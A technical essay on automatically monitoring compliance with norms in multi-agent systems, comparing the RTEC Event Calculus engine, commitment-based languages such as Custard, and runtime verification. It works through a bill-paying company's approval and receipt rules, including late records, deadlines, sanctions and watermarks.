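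Interval rules are shorter and prevent a common mistake. Suppose an agent is suspended while any of its receipts is overdue. A user might write one rule that starts the suspension when a receipt becomes overdue and another that ends it when a receipt stops being overdue. If the agent had two overdue receipts and filed one, the second rule would reinstate it too early. An interval rule that takes the union of the overdue periods handles this correctly without a special case.

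### Definitions in layers

With these tools, a user can build new definitions from earlier ones. The input events are payments and receipts. The state of each receipt depends only on these events, so it is at level 1. Suspension depends on the state of receipts, so it is at level 2. "A suspended agent makes a payment" depends on suspension, so it is at level 3.

RTEC processes the levels from the bottom up and stores the intervals of each level in a cache. If a1 pays p7 at minute 300, the engine looks up the stored intervals for a1's suspension, finds that the suspension began at minute 220, and reports the payment. It does not need to derive the suspension from the missing receipt again. Any other rules that mention suspension use the same stored intervals.

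This procedure requires that no definition depends on itself, even indirectly, because a cycle would leave no lowest level to start from. An extension of RTEC handles such cycles. Definitions can also depend on each other in ways that the rules don't state. In *Extending the Range of Temporal Specifications of the Run-Time Event Calculus*, Mantenoglou and Artikis describe a fluent for the interaction between two people, with the values "greeting" and "talking". No rule for "greeting" mentions "talking", but greeting ends when talking starts, so the engine cannot finish computing the intervals for "greeting" until it has computed when "talking" starts. If "talking" is on a higher level, the engine processes the values in the wrong order. Their solution for this case is to move both values to the same, higher level. "Due" and "overdue" depend on each other in a similar way, and the version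 of RTEC with delayed effects has its own procedure for finding a workable order.

### Forgetting old events

RTEC computes its results at regular query times. At query time q, it considers only events in the window (q − ω, q] and discards everything older. The amount of computation per query therefore depends on how much happened in the window, not on how long the stream has been running. A monitor that runs for a year does not have to search a year of records each time it looks for violations. The user chooses the window length ω and the time between queries.

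Suppose the window is 60 minutes long, and a1 makes another payment of 600 to p7 at minute 500. At the query at minute 510, the window is (450,510]. The approval for p7 dates from minute 10, so RTEC discarded the record hours ago. A monitor that checked N1 by looking for the approval event in the window would not find it and would wrongly report a violation.

RTEC avoids this false alarm if the user represents the approval as a fluent. When the interval of a simple fluent extends across the start of the window, RTEC keeps the interval's starting point, discards the rest, and recomputes the end from the events in the window. Keeping the starting point is safe because events inside the window cannot change when an earlier interval began. Here RTEC keeps minute 10 as the start of the approval. No event inside the window ends the approval, so it still holds at minute 500. Mantenoglou and colleagues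 reach the same result by giving the fluent an initial value at the start of each window.

Deadlines need similar treatment. With a 60-minute window, the engine discards a1's payment to p9 by minute 160, an hour before the receipt becomes overdue. The version of RTEC with delayed effects therefore computes the minimum information it must carry from one window to the next. Here it carries forward the fact that a receipt has been due since minute 100, so that the receipt still becomes overdue at minute 220.

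But the engine can only carry over what it has already processed. With queries every ten minutes and a 60-minute window, the window is (110,170] when the late approval for p9 arrives. The approval dates from minute 90, so the engine discards it unused. The engine therefore has no starting point to keep, and the accusation against the agents stands. A 120-minute window would have included the approval, but every query would have required more computation. An approval from before the monitor started causes the same problem at any window length, so the user has to supply the initial values by hand.

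Choosing ω therefore involves some guesswork. The engine in Mantenoglou's 2026 paper instead uses the rules to determine how long to keep each fact. It calculates how far back any rule looks for that kind of fact, and deletes the fact once no rule can use it. The rule that makes a receipt overdue looks back 120 minutes, so the engine could delete the start of a due period after 121 minutes. Mantenoglou proves that this method gives the same fluent values as the Event Calculus rules at every time point. However, the method assumes that events arrive in order, and the approval for p9 arrives out of order.

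### What automata express more easily

An automaton can also represent a lasting condition. For example, it needs only two states to track whether an agent is suspended. But a single automaton that tracks ten independent conditions can need 2^10, or 1,024, states, while RTEC stores ten lists of intervals. RTEC's rules can also compare an event with values from an earlier event, such as the payee and limit of an approval. Mantenoglou notes that CORE cannot express such relations.

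Sequences are more awkward in the Event Calculus. Artikis and colleagues say that RTEC can express them, but Mantenoglou and Artikis list "sequencing phenomena" as further work. These statements are compatible if expressing a sequence is possible but cumbersome, and the split payment suggests that it is. All conditions in a rule that initiates or terminates a fluent refer to the same moment, so the rules need an extra fluent to remember the earlier payment:

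```
initiatedAt(recent(P,X)=yes, T) <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,X), T),  X < 500
fi(recent(P,X)=yes, recent(P,X)=no, 60)
p(recent(P,X)=yes)
happensAt(split(P), T) <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,Y), T),  Y < 500,
    holdsAt(recent(P,X)=yes, T),  X + Y >= 500
```

The payment of 300 at minute 100 starts the value "yes" for recent(p9,300). That value still holds when a2 pays another 300 at minute 130, so the rules detect a split payment then. The interval excludes its own start, so a payment cannot pair with itself, but the rules also miss a split payment when both payments occur in the same minute. An automaton that reads events one after the other does not miss these cases.

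Three payments of 200 are even harder to handle in RTEC. The SASE+ pattern used a plus sign and a sum. The natural solution in RTEC is a fluent for the running total, but its definition is cyclic because each new total depends on the previous one.

An interval also provides less evidence than a match from an automaton, because it contains only a start and an end, not the events that produced them. By the time the monitor reports a violation, the engine may have discarded the records of those events. A company that wants to justify an accusation should therefore keep a separate log, where an investigator can look up the events at the interval's start and end.

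The company can combine approaches. An automaton could detect split payments and pass each one to RTEC as an input event, while fluents track approvals and receipts. If the window is long enough to include the late record, the approval for p9 holds over (90,1530], which includes the split payment at minute 130.

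## Norms in a form a monitor can check

An engine with all the records can report that an approval for p9 was in force at minute 130 and that a receipt from a1 was due until minute 220. To turn such results into verdicts, a monitor also needs N1 and N2 in a formal language. Formalizing them takes some care because norms contain words like "may", "must" and "approval", which do not describe anything a log records directly.

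### Ability, power and permission

Mantenoglou and colleagues use a committee vote as a test case, following a 2006 formalisation by Pitt and others. A member proposes a motion, another member seconds it, and voting begins. The chair then closes the ballot and declares the result. The fluent status(M) records the stage of motion M, changing from "proposed" to "voting" to "voted" and returning to "null" after the declaration. The examples in this table are loosely based on this procedure.

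| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ability | The agent can carry out the act | Any member can shout "closed" |
| Institutional power | The agent's act brings about a fact that the rules recognise | Only the chair can close the ballot |
| Permission | The agent breaks no norm by acting | The chair may close the ballot once everybody has voted |
| Prohibition | The agent breaks a norm by acting | The chair must not close the ballot earlier |
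| Obligation | The agent breaks a norm by not acting, usually by some deadline | The chair must declare the result within ten minutes |

A member who shouts "closed" produces an event, but the ballot stays open, so a monitor that treated the shout as a closure would wrongly reject every later vote. If the chair closes the ballot too early, the chair breaks a norm, but the ballot is still closed. A monitor that ignored the closure because it was forbidden would keep counting votes that have no effect.

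The rules that Mantenoglou and colleagues print for the motion's status test only its current value, not who sent the message. A version that also tests for power could look like this:

```
initiatedAt(status(M)=voted, T) <-
    happensAt(close_ballot(Ag,M), T),
    holdsAt(pow(Ag,close_ballot(M))=true, T)
holdsAt(pow(Ag,close_ballot(M))=true, T) <-
    holdsAt(role_of(Ag)=chair, T),
    holdsAt(status(M)=voting, T)
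```

These rules leave out permission, which belongs in a separate rule that reports a violation when the chair closes the ballot while votes are outstanding.

Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of a priest to distinguish permission, power and physical ability. His church forbids him to marry a mixed-religion couple unless both promise to bring up their children in his faith. If he marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married. If he falls ill, he keeps the power to marry them but is physically unable to hold the ceremony.

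Their main example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. A consumer asks for a quote, a merchant presents one, and the consumer's acceptance creates a contract. The merchant then sends the goods to a trusted server, the consumer sends it a payment order, and the server completes the exchange. In one version of the rules, a merchant has the power to present a quote to any consumer, but has permission only if the consumer asked for it or the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. The eleventh unsolicited quote is forbidden and may lead to a fine, but the consumer can still accept it and create a binding contract. In a stricter version, merchants have this power only after a request, so their first ten unsolicited quotes to a consumer are permitted but have no legal effect and serve only as advertising.

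The bill-paying company needs the same distinction. An unapproved payment of 900 breaks N1, but the money still leaves the account, and N2 still requires a receipt for the payment.

*Custard*, a language for norms over databases, includes authorisation, which is stronger than permission. In Chopra and Singh's *Custard* example, a company that stores medical records authorises a health coach to read a patient's data, and the coach can then expect access between one and ten days after asking. A refusal would violate the authorisation. However, Chopra and Singh assume that access controls always honour authorisations, and they define the set of violated authorisations as empty. A monitor built on this definition would never report that the system had locked out an authorised coach. They say their approach could support other definitions.

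### Which events count as what

A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction, and a letter with a certain wording counts as an offer. Such counts-as rules connect what people or programs observably do with the facts that norms mention. The philosopher John Searle called the former brute facts, such as possession of a book, and the latter institutional facts, such as ownership of it.

These rules also connect event recognition with norm checking. A pattern finds two payments of 300 to p9 within an hour. N1 then provides, in so many words, that they "count as one payment". If the split event from the last section also carries the total S, N1 becomes:

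```
happensAt(large_payment(P,X), T) <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,X), T),  X >= 500
happensAt(large_payment(P,S), T) <-
    happensAt(split(P,S), T)
covered(P,X,T) <-
    holdsAt(approved(P,L)=true, T),  L >= X
happensAt(violation(n1,P), T) <-
    happensAt(large_payment(P,X), T),
    not covered(P,X,T)
```

The first two rules define a large payment, and the last one is the norm. At minute 130, the two payments to p9 together count as a large payment of 600. When the late record is available, the approval covers that amount, so there is no violation.

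N1 does not specify when a combined payment counts as made. The formal rules date it to its last part, so they would accept an approval for p9 that came at minute 110, between the two payments. If they dated it to the first part, at minute 100, the same approval would be too late. The company has to choose one reading, preferably before an agent's record depends on it.

Approvals need a counts-as rule too. A message containing the word "approved" should count as an approval only if its sender has the power to approve payments. The record approve(a1,p7,900) does not name the sender, so the monitor has to rely on whoever wrote the record to have checked that the sender had this power.

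In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues show how parties can exploit a poor choice of evidence. Suppose a finance department has to pay a supplier. If a message from the department saying "we have paid" counts as fulfilment, the department can send the message, keep the money and avoid a sanction. If only the supplier's report that the money arrived counts, the supplier can withhold the report and have the department punished even though it paid. The paper requires the parties to agree in advance on what counts as fulfilment or violation and whom they trust to observe it. Here, the arrival of the money could count as fulfilment, with a trusted third party reporting it.

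N2 is open to the first kind of abuse. If any file called "receipt" counts, an agent can comply by uploading a blank page.

### The life cycle of a norm

Most norms are conditional. A norm becomes active once its condition is met, and the agent can then fulfil or violate it, or it can expire without either. The next table applies this to p9, with N1 interpreted as forbidding large payments to a payee while no approval is in force.

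| Stage | N1: no large payment to p9 without approval | N2: a receipt from a1 for p9 |
|---|---|---|
| Activated | From the start, as nobody has approved p9 yet | Minute 100, when a1 pays |
| Violated | At the moment of a large payment | Minute 220, if there is still no receipt |
| Fulfilled | Never, unless the norm has an end date | As soon as a1 files the receipt |
| Expired | Minute 90, when an approval lifts it for 24 hours | If the company releases a1 from the duty before minute 220 |

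The approval lifts the prohibition only for amounts up to 600, so a payment of 800 to p9 at minute 130 would still have violated N1.

An agent that does nothing complies with a prohibition but eventually violates an obligation. Chopra and Singh define violated commitments and fulfilled prohibitions with the same query, which returns cases where the norm's condition has occurred but the act in question has not occurred in the time allowed.

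A monitor can report the violation of a prohibition when it receives the record of the forbidden act. Failing to meet an obligation produces no such record, so something else has to trigger the report. The rules in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) declare a violation at the first event of any kind after the deadline. In the payment example, no record arrives after minute 170, so these rules alone would report neither violation of N2. The paper solves this problem by adding a special "alarm" event just after each deadline. Artikis and Sergot use a similar timeout event in NetBill, and the version of RTEC with delayed effects schedules the change itself.

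Chesani and colleagues also point out that an agent can never violate a commitment that has no deadline, because there is always time left to honour it. If N2 required agents to file receipts but set no deadline, a monitor could detect that an agent had filed one but could never report a failure to file.

A maintenance obligation requires an agent to keep something true for a whole period. In Chesani and colleagues' example of a car rental contract, the agency guarantees that the car will work throughout the rental. Like a prohibition, this obligation can be violated at any moment, and it is fulfilled only when the period ends. Chesani and colleagues treat the first failure as final. Modgil and colleagues, whose example is the duty to drive on the left, let the status switch between violated and fulfilled for as long as the agent is driving. The choice affects how many violations are counted.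 If a company has to keep 1,000 in an account all day and the balance dips below that twice, it has broken its duty once on the first view and twice on the second.

It also matters whether a duty continues after the agent violates it. In Artikis and Sergot's rules, the timeout ends the obligation to pay, and only the sanction remains. The state "overdue" from the last section suggests instead that the agent still owes the receipt. N2 does not specify which applies, although most companies would presumably still want the receipt.

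### Different ways to write N2

The fluent receipt_state from the last section is an Event Calculus version of N2. Artikis and Sergot write all norms this way, with fluents for what each agent is able, empowered, permitted and obliged to do, so a user can query the program for which of these hold for any agent at any time. They suggest offering this as a service to the agents themselves, which might prevent some violations, since an agent may not know that it has an obligation.

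Chesani and colleagues express norms as commitments from a debtor to a creditor. With N as the number of the payment, N2 becomes:

```
create(pay(Ag,P,X,N),
       C(Ag, company, property(e(T1,T2), receipt_filed(N))),
       T) <-
    T1 = T + 1,  T2 = T + 120
```

When agent Ag makes payment N at time T, it becomes committed to the company that somebody will file the receipt for N at some point between T1 and T2. The letter e means "at some point", and replacing it with u would change this to "throughout". The notation shows to whom the agent owes the duty. It also allows amounts and deadlines that the writer of the norm doesn't yet know, such as a rental fee that depends on the type of car and the number of days.

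The person who fulfils a commitment need not be the one who owes it. A secretary can pay her manager's rental fee, and a2 could file a1's receipt under the rule above. If the company wants a1 to file its own receipts, the property in the rule must also include Ag.

Under the rules of Chesani and colleagues, an act fulfils a commitment only if it happens after the commitment begins. If a shop issued its receipt a minute before the payment went through and the agent filed it at once, the agent would still owe a receipt. The researchers note that earlier acts could be allowed to fulfil a commitment, but their framework does not yet support this.

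Modgil and colleagues represent each norm as a separate transition network, which is a set of states linked by arrows labelled with observations that the parties have agreed on. A network for N2 could have an arrow from "due" to "fulfilled" for a filed receipt and another from "due" to "violated" for the passing of the deadline. The contract itself can be in another formal language. The networks also help with norms that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. In their purchasing example, a buyer who hears that goods are in stock has seven days to either cancel the order or accept it and have the finance department pay. If the norm is violated, the path through the network gives a basic explanation. It can show that the buyer accepted but the department did not pay, so the company knows which of the two to ask.

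Custard works directly on the database tables where a company already keeps its records. Taking the minute as the unit of time, N2 could be:

```
commitment ReceiptCom agent to company
create     Paid
discharge  Receipt [ , Paid + 120]
```

A compiler turns each norm into database queries, one for each stage of the life cycle. These queries would be laborious to write by hand. The authorisation in the medical example has only three short clauses, but the query that finds its fulfilled cases runs to tens of lines with several levels of nesting. Custard pairs events through shared keys, so if each receipt contains the number of its payment, one receipt cannot discharge two payments.

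A receipt filed exactly 120 minutes after a payment is on time in the version by Chesani and colleagues, where the interval includes its end, but late in Custard, where the act must come strictly before the limit.

Chopra and Singh prove that a violation, once found, stays in the results as further events occur. The proof assumes that all records of events before a deadline have arrived by the time it passes. If a1 filed its receipt at minute 210 but the record arrived at minute 230, a query at minute 225 would report a violation, but a query at minute 235 would not.

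### Definitions that depend on each other

In NetBill, a consumer can make a contract only while not suspended, and can become suspended by breaking a contract. The definitions of "contract" and "suspended" therefore refer to each other, forming a cycle that the original RTEC cannot process.

Some circular definitions are meaningless because no answer is consistent with them. Suppose that, at any given moment, an agent has a contract exactly when it is not suspended, and is suspended exactly when it has a contract. If it is not suspended, it has a contract, so it is suspended. If it is suspended, it has no contract, so it is not suspended.

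The NetBill rules avoid this because every effect begins after its cause. Suppose a consumer accepts a quote at minute 22 and has not paid by the deadline at minute 32. The contract holds from minute 23 because the consumer was not suspended at minute 22. The suspension holds from minute 33 because the consumer still owed the payment at minute 32. If the consumer tries to accept another quote at minute 40, whether this forms a new contract depends on the suspension. Each condition depends on an earlier one, so tracing them back eventually leads to the start of the window, where the initial values are given.

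Mantenoglou and colleagues call such a set of rules "locally stratified". Fluents that depend on each other share one level, and within that level the engine treats each time point as a separate layer. A statement about minute 40 can therefore depend on statements about minute 39 or earlier, but not on itself.

The status of a motion is also cyclic, since "proposed" depends on "null", "null" on "voted", "voted" on "voting", and "voting" on "proposed". Suppose a motion is already proposed at the start of the window. A member seconds it at minute 10, the chair closes the ballot at 20 and declares the result at 30, and a member proposes the motion again at 40. The new proposal takes effect only if the status is "null" at minute 40. To check this, the engine works back through the declaration, the closing and the seconding to the initial value.

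The engine stores each answer as it goes. If somebody proposes the motion a second time at minute 50, the engine only has to check what has changed since minute 40. It finds that the motion is already proposed, so the second proposal has no effect. Without the stored answers, it would have to go through the whole chain again, and in the worst case the work would grow with the square of the window's length rather than in proportion to it.

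Cyclic definitions also make it possible to add up payments:

```
initiatedAt(total(P)=S+X, T) <-
    happensAt(pay(Ag,P,X), T),  X < 500,
    holdsAt(total(P)=S, T)
```

This catches three payments of 200 to one payee if the total starts at zero and another rule subtracts each payment after an hour. However, two payments of 300 in the same minute would each set the total to 300, because both would start from zero, so the monitor would miss a split payment of 600. Chesani and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no two events happen at the same instant. A company with many agents can't rely on that assumption unless its time stamps are very precise.

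### Duties that begin with a violation

Some obligations, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, exist only because somebody has broken another norm. In the car rental contract, the agency has to replace a broken car within two days if the breakdown comes early enough in the rental. If it misses this deadline, it owes the customer 20 dollars for each day of delay. The monitor can detect after two days that the agency owes something, but it can't calculate the total until the replacement arrives.

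This is fairly easy to express with events and fluents, because a violation can activate another norm just as a payment does. Suppose an agent with an overdue receipt has to send the manager an explanation within 60 minutes. For a1's payment to p9, this duty begins at minute 220 and ends at minute 280. If a1 sends an explanation at minute 240, it fulfills the second norm but has still violated the first. The monitor therefore needs a separate status for each norm, so that the explanation doesn't erase the violation.

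In Custard, a norm can also depend on the number of earlier violations. In the medical example, third parties must not pass on patient data. If one does so more than twice within a year, the company that stores the data must declare it "out of compliance" within ten days. Under Chopra and Singh's definition of aggregates, the count takes effect only at the end of the year. They delay it because some totals can fall again, and an early verdict might then have to be withdrawn. But a count of violations can only go up, so the delay serves no purpose here. A party that passed on data three times in January could keep doing so until the end of the year before the company had any duty to declare it out of compliance.

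### Norms in conflict

Suppose a contract obliges the company's agents to pay p9 600 by minute 200, and nobody has approved the payment. The agents violate N1 if they pay and the contract if they don't. Artikis and Sergot warn against specifications in which an agent is both obliged and forbidden to do the same thing. They also describe a less obvious case, in which a consumer is obliged to pay a certain price but permitted to pay less.

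The monitor's reasoning stays consistent during such a conflict because the obligation and the prohibition are separate fluents, which can both hold at once. The monitor reports whichever violation occurs. It can also warn the company by intersecting the two fluents' intervals to find when an agent is forbidden to carry out a duty. This run-time check is useful because Artikis and Sergot's program cannot prove in advance that no such conflict will arise.

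At minute 100 the agents still have time to ask for an approval, and the conflict disappears if they get one. The conflict becomes unavoidable only if the manager refuses or does not answer before minute 200. The company then has to decide which norm takes priority, and the monitor can apply that decision only if somebody has written it as a further rule.

The same problem can arise when an agent holds two roles with incompatible duties. Artikis and Sergot suggest setting the entry conditions so that no agent can qualify for both roles at once. This works only if agents must meet the conditions for as long as they hold the role, not just when they apply.

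### Sanctions that change later permissions

Even a simple sanction such as a fine needs careful rules. In NetBill, a merchant who presents a forbidden quote loses a fixed amount from its account, plus interest if its current balance is too low. Under these two rules, a merchant who cannot pay even with an overdraft could go on sending forbidden quotes without a penalty. Artikis and Sergot therefore add suspension. After 100 unsolicited quotes to any one consumer, a merchant loses the power to present valid quotes to any consumer. It regains the power if the count later falls, for instance because old quotes no longer count.

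A sanction can also depend on earlier violations. In a sample run of NetBill, an agent called ag3 accepts a quote of 23 for a book at time 22, although it cannot afford the price. It has the power to accept but not permission, so a contract is formed and the program records a violation without imposing a sanction. At time 25, ag3 tries to give up its role as a consumer, but fails because an agent with an outstanding payment has no power to leave. It pays only 13 at time 28, and the deadline passes at time 32. A consumer with no earlier violations would be suspended for ten time points, but ag3 loses the consumer role altogether because of its earlier violation.

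A suspended consumer keeps its unfulfilled obligations, but one that loses its role also loses the obligations that come with it. An agent with many unfulfilled obligations might therefore prefer to lose the role, even though that is the harsher penalty. A company that adopted these rules would probably want outstanding obligations to remain in force after the role is lost.

The appropriate response may also depend on why an agent disobeyed. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring behaviour from assessing the type of disobedience and choosing a response. The system it describes punishes some disobedience but also logs it as a sign that the norm may need reform. It punishes trolls too, but excludes them from the reform process. This is a reason for a monitor to record violations and sanctions as separate facts, so that a later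 assessment can change the sanction without altering the record of what happened.

Once sanctions change what agents may do, one wrong verdict can lead to others. Suppose the company automatically suspends any agent that violates N1, and suspended agents may not make payments. At minute 130, the monitor has no record of an approval for p9, so it suspends a1 and a2. If a1 pays another bill at minute 150, the monitor reports a second violation. When the approval arrives at minute 170, the monitor must withdraw the first accusation and also undo the suspensions and the second accusation, which depend on it.

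## When a verdict can be given and when it must be revised

The monitor's accusation at minute 130 is wrong because a record is late. For some norms, a monitor could never reach a verdict even if every record arrived instantly, because it has only the part of the run that has happened so far, and the norm may concern everything the agents will ever do. Researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks running programs against formal specifications, have worked out which norms a monitor can decide from a finite trace.

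### What a finite trace can establish

Suppose for now that the monitor receives every record immediately and in order. A property is a condition that a whole run either satisfies or breaks. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a safety property as one for which every violating run breaks the property irreparably after finitely many steps. "A suspended agent never makes a payment" is a safety property, because once a suspended agent has paid, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

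A liveness property is one that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy, so no finite trace can show a violation. An example is a duty without a deadline, such as "a1 eventually files the receipt for this payment".

The table applies this to five possible rules for the bill-paying company.

| Rule | Can a finite trace show a violation? | Can it show compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A suspended agent never pays | Yes | No |
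| This payment eventually gets a receipt | No | Yes |
| This payment gets a receipt within 120 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Every payment eventually gets a receipt | No | No |
| Every payment gets a receipt within 120 minutes | Yes | No |

The second and third rules differ because of the deadline. If a trace runs past minute 220 and contains no receipt from a1 for p9, a1 has violated the third rule whatever happens next. The trace must contain an event later than minute 220, which is why some versions of N2 needed an alarm event.

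The fourth rule is harder to monitor than the second. At any point, the agents could still satisfy it by filing all the missing receipts and never paying again, or break it by making one more payment and never filing the receipt. If the company had left the deadline out of N2, no monitor could ever have given a verdict on the norm as a whole.

Bollig calls a property monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would settle it. Safety properties are monitorable, and so are co-safety properties, such as the second rule. Every run that satisfies a co-safety property has permanently satisfied it after finitely many steps. If two norms are monitorable, so is the norm that requires both. The fourth rule is not monitorable.

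*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses a weaker notion than Bollig's, which requires only that at least one finite trace could settle the property in a given direction. The rule "either the agent's second action is to file a report, or it keeps filing reports for ever" meets the weaker notion but not Bollig's. If the second action is a report, the agent has complied, but if it is anything else, no later record can settle the matter. A company can use the weaker notion to judge whether a monitor is worth starting, and Bollig's to judge whether it will always be worth keeping on.

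### Three verdicts or four

A three-valued monitor outputs "complied with" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the usual names for three kinds of trace prefix. A good prefix guarantees compliance, a bad prefix guarantees a violation, and an ugly prefix cannot be extended to a good or bad one, so the monitor will output "undecided" forever.

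Bollig proves that a definite verdict is permanent. The proof is that if every continuation of a trace satisfies the property, so does every continuation of any longer trace that begins with that trace.

The verdict "undecided" covers situations that a manager would want to tell apart. At minute 200, a three-valued monitor returns "undecided" both for the rule that a1 never pays while suspended and for the rule that it eventually files its receipt for p9. If the run stopped there, a1 would have complied with the first rule and broken the second. Some monitors therefore use four verdicts, splitting "undecided" into what *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls "presumably true" and "presumably false".

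*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) also reaches four verdicts, but it starts from the assumption that runs end. This suits the many agents that do a job and then stop. The finished trace can be judged as a whole, and until then the monitor has to allow for the run either stopping or continuing. An agent can therefore violate "eventually files a receipt" by ending its run without filing one. But somebody has to decide when the run ends. If the company counts a run as over when it closes its books for the month, it has in effect set a deadline for filing the receipt.

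### N1 as a formula

The standard language for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of moments with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* uses a version that interprets these operators on finite traces. Basic LTL can express that an approval comes before a payment, but it cannot set time limits in minutes, refer to amounts or use variables for payees. Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits on the operators (the "metric" part) and variables that range over agents, payees and amounts (the "first-order" part).

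For N1, the important operator is "once", which looks back in time. With t(i) for the time of the i-th event in the trace, its definition is:

```
once[a,b] F  holds at event i  if, for some j <= i,
    F holds at event j   and   a <= t(i) - t(j) <= b
```

The approval condition for a single large payment is then:

```
always  for all Ag, P, X:
    pay(Ag,P,X)  and  X >= 500
    implies  once[0,1440]  for some B, L:
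                 approve(B,P,L)  and  L >= X
```

When a1 pays 900 to p7 at minute 40, the formula requires an approval for p7 of at least 900 within the previous 1,440 minutes. The approval at minute 10 qualifies. Any agent could have obtained it, because B need not equal Ag. The payments of 300 to p9 satisfy the formula trivially, so the rule about adding payments together needs another formula.

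"Once" is a special case of "since". "F since G" means that G was true at some earlier moment and F has been true at every event after that. If the company allowed managers to revoke approvals, it could replace the last part of the formula with "no revocation for P since an approval for P". N2 needs the forward-looking operator "eventually within 120 minutes", so the monitor has to wait up to 120 minutes before it can evaluate that part.

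MonPoly is a monitor for this logic that checks policies while a log is still growing. According to Heinzl and Nissl, it also supports aggregation, so it may be suitable for adding up small payments. They list two related tools that are useful if someone disputes the result. VeriMon has a machine-checked proof that its algorithm follows the definition of the logic. WhyMon produces a proof tree for each verdict, and a separate verified program checks the tree. They found no other temporal reasoner with documented output that a user can check this way.

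### A verdict on a property or a list of instances

A runtime verification monitor of Bollig's kind checks whether a run satisfies a property, whereas an event recognition engine lists every occurrence of an activity. A monitor for the whole of norm N2 outputs "violated" when a1 misses its deadline at minute 220. That verdict is permanent, so the output stays the same when a2 misses its own deadline at minute 250. An engine that detects overdue receipts reports both missed deadlines.

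First-order monitors close most of this gap, since they can report which agent, payee and amount violated the formula each time. Event Calculus work on norms narrows it from the other side, using fluents and intervals to give verdicts on individual commitments. For the bill-paying company, a violation is both an instance of an activity and a failure of a property, so either kind of tool could detect it.

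Which tool is more convenient depends on the pattern. Heinzl and Nissl compared eleven symbolic formalisms on nine patterns of attack on a computer. In one pattern, a process reads a password file and opens an outside connection within ten minutes. Metric first-order temporal logic and event patterns express this directly, while RTEC needs a workaround, much as it did for split payments. Another pattern follows a chain of processes, each started by the one before, back to a file downloaded in the last 72 hours. VeriMon can express this with recursion, and RTEC may be able to with an extension, but Heinzl and Nissl found no way to write it in the event-pattern language they assessed. They add that nobody has proved any of these patterns to be inexpressible.

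RTEC treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so at minute 130 it would infer that nobody had approved p9. Someone working in runtime verification would first ask whether the records are sufficient to decide this.

### A record that arrives late

The theorem about permanent verdicts does not prevent a reversal when an event arrives late. At minute 130, the trace contains two payments to p9 within the hour and no earlier approval for p9. No continuation of the trace can add an earlier approval, so a three-valued monitor outputs "violated" as a permanent verdict. At minute 170, an approval for p9 arrives with event time 90. The theorem covers only events added to the end of the trace, so it does not apply to this approval, which belongs in the middle.

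Heinzl and Nissl make this distinction in general terms. The usual third verdict covers uncertainty about how a trace will continue, but when past records are missing, the monitor must consider how the gaps in the trace so far might be filled.

How much a late record can change depends on what a conclusion rests on, as the next table shows for the payment example.

| Conclusion | What it rests on | Could a late record overturn it? |
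|---|---|---|
| Two payments of 300 to p9 took place within an hour | Presence of two events | No |
| Small payments to p9 within an hour reached at least 500 | A minimum total | No, as amounts are positive |
| Those payments came to exactly 600 | An exact total | Yes, by another small payment |
| An approval of 900 for p7 preceded the large payment | Presence of an event | No |
| Nobody had approved p9 by minute 130 | Absence | Yes, by an approval |
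| a1 filed no receipt for p9 by minute 220 | Absence | Yes, by a receipt |
| An agent was suspended without a break from minute 220 to 400 | Absence of a reinstatement | Yes, by a reinstatement |

An agent violates N1 or N2 by failing to do something, so a late record can overturn a finding of violation under either norm. A late record can also overturn a finding of compliance with N1. After minute 170, the approval of 600 exactly covers the combined payment to p9. If a record then arrived of another payment of 100, made at minute 120, the total would be 700 and the agents would have violated N1.

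A pattern's selection policy can make a match depend on the absence of events without the pattern's author noticing. Strict contiguity allows no other event between the two payments, so a late record of any event at minute 115 would invalidate the match. The match would survive under a policy that allows free skipping.

All this assumes that records are only added, but sources also correct or retract them. If the finance office discovered that it had entered the approval for p7 under the wrong payee, even a conclusion that depends only on the presence of events would have to be withdrawn.

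A company can write its norms to avoid some of this waiting. Suppose it required every payment of 500 or more to quote an approval number. The monitor could then identify a large payment without one as a violation from the payment record alone. To check that a quoted number is genuine, it would still have to look for a record that might arrive late.

### Watermarks and final verdicts

A provisional verdict becomes final when no record that could change it will still arrive. To determine this, the monitor needs an assumption about delivery, which stream-processing systems often express as a watermark. A watermark of 130 means that no record with an event time of 130 or earlier is expected from now on. This assumption may be based on a known limit on delays or on heartbeats, which are regular messages that a source sends even when it has no new records.

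Suppose the company can guarantee that every record arrives within 90 minutes of its event, and that nobody retracts records. The verdicts then become final at these times:

| Norm and payment | First verdict | Final |
|---|---|---|
| N1, a1's payment to p7 | Complied with, at 40 | At 40 |
| N2, a1's receipt for p7 | Complied with, at 150 | At 150 |
| N1, combined payment to p9 | Violated, at 130; changed to complied with at 170 | After 220 |
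| N2, a1's receipt for p9 | Violated, after 220 | After 310 |
| N2, a2's receipt for p9 | Violated, after 250 | After 340 |

The monitor can give the first two verdicts immediately because it has already received the events they depend on. For the combined payment to p9, it needs all the approvals and small payments up to minute 130, the last of which could arrive as late as minute 220. For a1's receipt, it needs all receipts up to minute 220, the last of which could arrive as late as minute 310. Final accusations under N2 therefore come 90 minutes after the deadlines.

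A watermark can be wrong if records take longer to arrive than expected. If the company believed that 60 minutes was long enough to wait for late records, the accusation over p9 would become final after minute 190. The approval from minute 90 arrives before then, at minute 170, but the watermark has already reached 109, which implies that no record from minute 90 is outstanding. If the monitor discards the approval, as many systems would, the agents' violation becomes final because of a wrong assumption about network delay. It would be safer to reopen the verdict and report that the assumption has failed.

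Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on recent intrusion detectors that work from records of what processes do on a computer. In 28 of them, the designers trusted the records or declared tampering out of scope. None of the 38 papers specifies which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

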